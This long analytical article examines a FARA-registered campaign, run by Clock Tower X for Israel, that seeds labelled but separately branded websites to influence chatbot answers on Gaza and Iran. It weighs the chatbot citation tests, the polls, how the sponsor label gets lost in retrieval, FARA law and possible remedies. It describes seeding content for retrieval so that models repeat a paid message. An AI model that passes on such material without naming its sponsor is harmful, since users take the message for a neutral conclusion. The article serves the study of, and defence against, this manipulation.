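News reports usually call this a $100,000 campaign. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports two invoices in Piro's filings, one for $900,000 in April and one for $100,000 in June. The larger invoice covers research, scripts and production for digital and social media, so it's unclear how much of the $1 million was spent on the site.

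Politico revealed the project on 14 August and reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity had cited Hanover when asked neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. According to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, Politico also cautioned that these citations didn't prove that the models had trained on the material or that the campaign had influenced their answers overall.

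Accounts differ on who ran those tests. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026), in the British outlet Novara Media, attributes them to Piro. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* and Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza* attribute them to Politico. The difference matters because Piro sells a service for influencing chatbots and would benefit from a good result.

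Politico is more likely to have done the testing. Piro's filings don't mention influencing AI, and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg described the job to Politico as putting "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". He had little reason to give a reporter evidence that the site was influencing chatbots. Novara's version is still plausible, because the people behind Hanover do test chatbots. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) is based on 20 questions to ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory, which the chatbot rejected every time.

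Novara put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and by 21 August it had found no citations of Hanover. But The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on the site when asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?" That is almost word for word the title of a Hanover report, so few questions were more likely to lead Perplexity to the site.

These results can all be correct. The testers used different questions on different days, and the web changed between tests, partly because of the reporting. When Politico ran its test, almost nobody had written about Hanover's site. A week later, a search for Hanover also returned articles exposing it. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from Hanover, it linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy" over the institute's funding, with links to the Quincy Institute's work.

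Hanover also shows that chatbots can cite material they weren't trained on. Its reports went online after Common Crawl's July crawl had closed, and Politico found chatbots citing them within about a week of the first batch. That is too soon for training to be the cause, but retrieval explains it. The Clock Tower X sites have been online for many more months, but they may also have benefited only from retrieval.

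### Traffic, polls and official complaints

The low traffic to the Clock Tower X sites suggests that few people follow links to them from anywhere, including the campaign's own text messages. But traffic is a poor measure of how often chatbots use the pages, because people can read an answer without opening its sources.

American opinion of Israel has continued to fall. In Pew's spring 2026 survey, 60% of adults had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Among those under 50, it was 70%, according to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. In February, Gallup found for the first time that more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis. An AP-NORC poll published in July found that 31% considered Israel's military actions in Gaza genocide.

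An Israeli official complained to the broadcaster Kan that Parscale "was supposed to improve the situation" and asked what he had done with the money. A former senior figure in Israel's public diplomacy told Ynet that the effort was "a terrible hoax". Both spoke anonymously about Parscale's campaign or public diplomacy as a whole, and neither cited a measurement of chatbot answers.

Ynet's headlines show how easily the two subjects are conflated. On 27 August it published an article about Hanover in both English and Hebrew. The summary of Wullman (2026) in *124 reports in nine days* says that the strategy may shape chatbot answers even as Israel's standing falls. In the Hebrew headline, Ynet declared that the effort to influence ChatGPT had failed.

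The polls can't support that headline. Pew compared opinion in one spring with the next, and the Clock Tower X network didn't exist for about half of that year. The survey also came before the first published citation of the network's sites. During the same period, Americans saw the war in Gaza continue and their own country join Israel in a war against Iran. Either could have affected their opinion more than anything a chatbot told them. Opinion might have fallen just as far, or slightly further, without the websites. For the same reason, a recovery in the polls wouldn't have shown that the websites worked.

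Cleveland-Stout thinks that Parscale is "having success in influencing chatbots" but not in changing the polls, "which is what Israel actually cares about". The published tests support the first claim only if "influencing" means getting cited. One measure of success in the contract is "sentiment movement" among the people reached, so Israel has reason to judge the firm by public opinion. Cleveland-Stout doubts that any publicity could improve that opinion, because he thinks Americans are reacting to Israel's policies and the Israeli government has mistaken a political problem for a marketing one.

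## Is this disclosed advocacy or manipulation?

People disagree about whether a government should publish websites to influence chatbots' answers, whether or not the websites changed any. Clock Tower X disclosed its work to the Justice Department and labeled its pages, so it has a good case that it hid nothing from anyone who looked. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer based on one of those pages may see neither the filing nor the label, and American law doesn't clearly require anyone to show the reader either one.

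### Parscale's defence

When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the sites, he replied, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," and said his filings already disclosed them. In July 2026, after Vice President JD Vance told the podcaster Joe Rogan about a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail talks with Iran, Parscale responded that everything he did "is publicly disclosed through the FARA process", according to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*. Vance hadn't named Parscale, but he had referred to Time's article on the contract.

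That is largely true of the websites. All 11 that the newspaper found carried the label, and some people who work for foreign governments never register at all. But the disclosure has gaps. The agreement covering April 2026 didn't appear in the public register until June, and the firm won't release its data on how chatbots use the sites.

Parscale also defended the content, telling the Washington Examiner that his team was addressing "demonstrably false claims by Iran" and by outlets that repeat them without checking. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said the published facts agreed with longstanding US policy. But a government that pays to change opinion abroad is seeking influence, even if the content is true and agrees with US policy.

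The network publishes rebuttals, but it also argues for war with Iran. The newspaper found articles about the need to fight Iran and the chance that American intervention would bring democracy there. Shaw found one that presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict Iran had started in 1979. Drop Site found an article asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another cast doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl who died in 2024. Some of these are disputed factual claims and others are opinions about who was to blame. Governments commonly make such arguments, but they go beyond "correcting falsehoods".

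### Were the chatbots' sources already skewed?

Parscale thought AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel information, according to Axios. If he was right, the websites could be adding a missing perspective.

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, tried to show such a skew in *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* by asking chatbots which sources they relied on. ChatGPT put Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds, in its top group with Reuters. The Associated Press and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz came next, followed by the New York Times and the Times of Israel. Perplexity listed Al Jazeera first. Gemini's list included three strong critics of Israeli policy, +972 Magazine, Mondoweiss and B'Tselem, but left out pro-Israel groups on the grounds that they do public relations.

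The method is weak because ChatGPT has no log of the sources it has cited to all its users over a month, so when someone asks for a breakdown, it writes a plausible one. The article describes no count of citations in real answers. Even if ChatGPT's list is accurate, two of the outlets on it are Israeli. The Free Beacon also suggested that reliance on outlets like Al Jazeera might explain why chatbots accused Israel of genocide and of causing famine. But on famine, Gemini pointed to humanitarian organisations and UN bodies, and Grok quoted the UN secretary-general.

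The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) offers better evidence because it is based on the chatbots' citations. The foundation, a hawkish Washington think tank that generally supports Israel, studied answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and found that 52% of them cited what it classed as state-aligned propaganda. That figure combines all three conflicts, so it doesn't show how skewed the answers on Gaza were, or in which direction.

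FDD says this happens because many established news organisations block AI companies' crawlers, while state-backed outlets are free to read. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* makes the same argument. If that is the cause, Clock Tower X's sites add to the problem, because they are also free material distributed for a government. A chatbot answer citing both Al Jazeera and Allyvia would have two state-backed sources and might have no independent one.

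The comparison does show a double standard, because a chatbot can also cite Al Jazeera without mentioning Qatar. But Al Jazeera is a well-known news organisation with its own reporters, and a user who sees its name can easily find out who owns it, whereas few people would recognise the name Allyvia. Clock Tower X evidently considers Al Jazeera a usable source, since Paxpoint's article on Palestinian prisoner payments cites it in a footnote.

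### What the critics object to

Craig Holman, who studies lobbying at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He was criticising the whole campaign, including its use of influencers, but said in particular that he had never heard of any lobbying interest manipulating search results. The technique is less new than he implied, since companies have paid to improve their search rankings for decades, but a registered foreign agent promising its client results inside chatbot conversations does seem to be new.

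The sites' separate identities are a further problem. Cognitura, for example, calls itself a "research and education platform". If a chatbot cited Paxpoint, Allyvia and FactSignal together, they would look like three independent sources that agree, even though one firm runs all three for one client. A label on each page would correct that impression only for users who opened the pages.

Drop Site says the firm wrote chiefly for chatbots. People reading an advertisement can judge the message and the advertiser together, but a chatbot restates the message in its own words, and users may take it for a neutral assistant's conclusion.

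Writing a clear, well-sourced page in the hope that a chatbot will find it is not deceptive, and newspapers and charities do it too. The case for calling the campaign manipulation depends mostly on the separate brands and on what happens to the label. *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, asserts that the campaign directly affected chatbots' outputs, but the OECD warns readers not to treat the text as its official view.

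### How the label gets lost

The label identifies the material as "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". It adds that more information is available from the Justice Department, as in a promotional email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May. On the websites it sits at the bottom of the page. To reach a chatbot's user, it has to survive several steps:

1. The search system has to pass the label to the model, and an extract may leave out the footer.
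2. The model has to treat the label as relevant. A footer looks like a copyright notice, and the user asked about Gaza or Iran rather than about the publisher.
3. The model has to put the sponsor in its answer, near the claim. The list of sources usually gives a page title or web address, and "Paxpoint" doesn't suggest a government.
4. If the answer omits the sponsor, the user has to open the page and scroll to the bottom.

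The Intercept described an even longer route, in which users would first have to ask the chatbot for its sources. Chatbots that search the web usually show links without being asked. But if a model learned the claim in training, there may be no link, and developers often strip repeated footers from web pages before training on them.

Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, but Perplexity and Copilot didn't. Those two were also the ones Drop Site had found citing the network, so their failure to mention the campaign matters more than such a small test might suggest.

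The three successes are less reassuring. A question that names Paxpoint is about the publisher, so it can prompt the chatbot to look up who runs it, and a search for the name may also return news reports about Parscale. A question about whether the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners gives no such prompt, and Paxpoint would be one of perhaps twenty pages in the search results.

An audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, suggests how large the difference could be. NewsGuard's analysts published it in Politico on 25 September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises the results. The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified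 a cited site as partisan.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Judging from the percentages, each chatbot gave 24 answers, and 81 answers in total cited a partisan site. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the three that had identified Paxpoint's sponsor, gave 39 of those 81 answers but revealed a site's affiliation at most once. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

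The two tests aren't fully comparable. American groups run the lookalike sites, so those sites have no FARA label. A chatbot might do better with a page that states its sponsor. NewsGuard also chose prompts involving sites it already knew about, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

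Chatbots can sometimes recognise state sources. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In one answer, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

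That test didn't include Israeli material, and it measured whether chatbots caught falsehoods. Many of Clock Tower X's articles make selective arguments from real events, and a chatbot could confirm every fact in one of them without telling the user that Israel had paid for the selection.

### What the law covers

FARA relies on publicity rather than banning foreign propaganda. Congress passed it hoping that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA.us*. FARA's labelling requirement applies to foreign agents, according to LobbyComply Blog's *U.S. DOJ Proposes Changes to FARA Regulations* (2025).

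OpenAI has no duty under FARA to repeat the label when ChatGPT paraphrases Paxpoint, because paraphrasing doesn't make the company Israel's agent. An agent acts at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, and nothing in the filings suggests that Israel has such an arrangement with an AI company over these pages.

Clock Tower X does have a duty, but its extent is unclear. The statute covers an agent who transmits informational materials or causes someone else to transmit them. A prosecutor could argue that a firm paid to produce results "on GPT conversations" causes the chatbot to pass on its message. The firm could reply that it labelled everything it published and doesn't control the chatbot's wording. The firm's position looks stronger, but the argument appears to be untested in court.

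FARA requires a "conspicuous" statement, which raises the more conventional question of whether a footer is prominent enough. Covington, a law firm that advises clients on FARA, says in *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions, Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025) that the current regulations are unclear about labelling online material. The Justice Department last amended the regulations in 2007.

In January 2025, the Justice Department (2025) proposed rules that would define informational materials for the first time and tie the definition to efforts to influence American policy or public opinion, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), explained that the rules would also standardise the labels on these materials and require the labels to include location information.

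The department has not published a final version. In August 2026 it announced, without giving a target date, that it was considering a rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, including clearer requirements for labelling digital media, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). A clearer rule could require Clock Tower X to put its label at the top of the page, where a search extract might be more likely to include it. The rule would still apply to the agent's page, not to the chatbot's answer.

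### Complaints and political reactions

No federal enforcement action or formal congressional inquiry into the contract has come to light. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, directed the Justice Department to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance under FARA. Lawyers widely saw this as a retreat from criminal cases. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the law firm Wiley described criminal enforcement as "relatively quiet". The department's reminder concerned people who fail to disclose their work, whereas Clock Tower X registered.

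A Democratic congressional candidate named Newkirk, who was challenging Representative Greg Stanton in an Arizona primary, filed a complaint with the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accusing Israel of election interference. Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* reported that it concerned AI-written text messages sent to voters in the name of "Friends for Peace", which Newkirk said didn't exist. The complaint didn't cover the websites.

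Criticism in Washington has mostly been about influencers. Vance accused the campaign of paying them to attack him and the Iran talks. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican critic of Israel, told the Washington Examiner that Vance "might be getting a taste of what I got". Neither man's reported remarks dealt with chatbots.

### The AI companies' replies

In October 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Market Brew and Havas about the Clock Tower X contract and their protections against manipulation. Only TikTok replied. When the Washington Examiner asked in spring 2026, OpenAI didn't respond and Google declined to comment. Anthropic said it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make them less common.

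Anthropic did not say in its answer whether a labelled government page counts as low-quality. Paxpoint's article on prisoner payments cites established newspapers in its footnotes, so it might pass a review that checked only for errors or poor sourcing.

The companies were more forthcoming when NPR asked about foreign propaganda in general. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". OpenAI pointed to its policy of using reliable sources, and Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources themselves. Google objected that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative. Meta said it filters the data its models learn from. In the replies NPR reported, no company committed to telling users when a foreign government had paid for a cited page.

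### Showing sponsors, lowering rankings or excluding sites

The simplest remedy is to show the sponsor next to the citation. An AI company could compile a list of websites from FARA filings and attach a notice whenever its chatbot cited one of them. The notice would appear even if the search extract had left out the footer. NewsGuard's extension already adds ratings inside two chatbots, so displaying the notice shouldn't be difficult.

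Such a list would cover only agents who register. A government that ran its websites secretly would get no notice, which would put the more honest campaign at a disadvantage. The companies would also have to decide how to treat state-funded broadcasters such as Al Jazeera.

Where a disclosure appears also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and included no caution until the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, thought this was better than no caution but doubted that it was enough. A sponsor's name at the end of a long answer would have the same weakness.

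A company could instead rank government-sponsored pages lower, so that its chatbot used them only when it had few other sources. Companies already differ in how they treat sources. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked up a group of these websites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Lower ranking would help least on obscure subjects, where a demoted page may still be among the few available. Wack's research found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce, so giving chatbots access to more good journalism might help more than demoting bad pages.

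Excluding the sites altogether would stop chatbots from citing them, but it would also keep them from users who want to know what Israel's government argues. It might not remove the claims from chatbots' answers either. When GDI blocked 191 websites from Claude's searches, the model's agreement with pro-Kremlin claims didn't clearly change.

Exclusion would also give more power to companies that rarely explain how they choose sources. In *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), law professor Klonick and online-influence researcher DiResta describe how Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations averaged 3.83% from mid-July to 7 August 2026, then fell to 0.52% within days. OpenAI gave no public explanation, so outsiders could only guess at the cause. Klonick and DiResta argue that such decisions can reshape what the public learns, and that no one outside the company can contest them. Their article isn't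 about Israel, but a company could also drop Paxpoint or +972 Magazine without explanation.

Showing who sponsored a page avoids most of that danger because the page stays available and users can see what the company added. Ranking such pages lower or excluding them would be easier to defend if companies published their rules and applied them to every government. At present, a correction can be as hard to see as the original problem. For example, after NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Microsoft's search summaries had answered badly, those questions stopped producing summaries.
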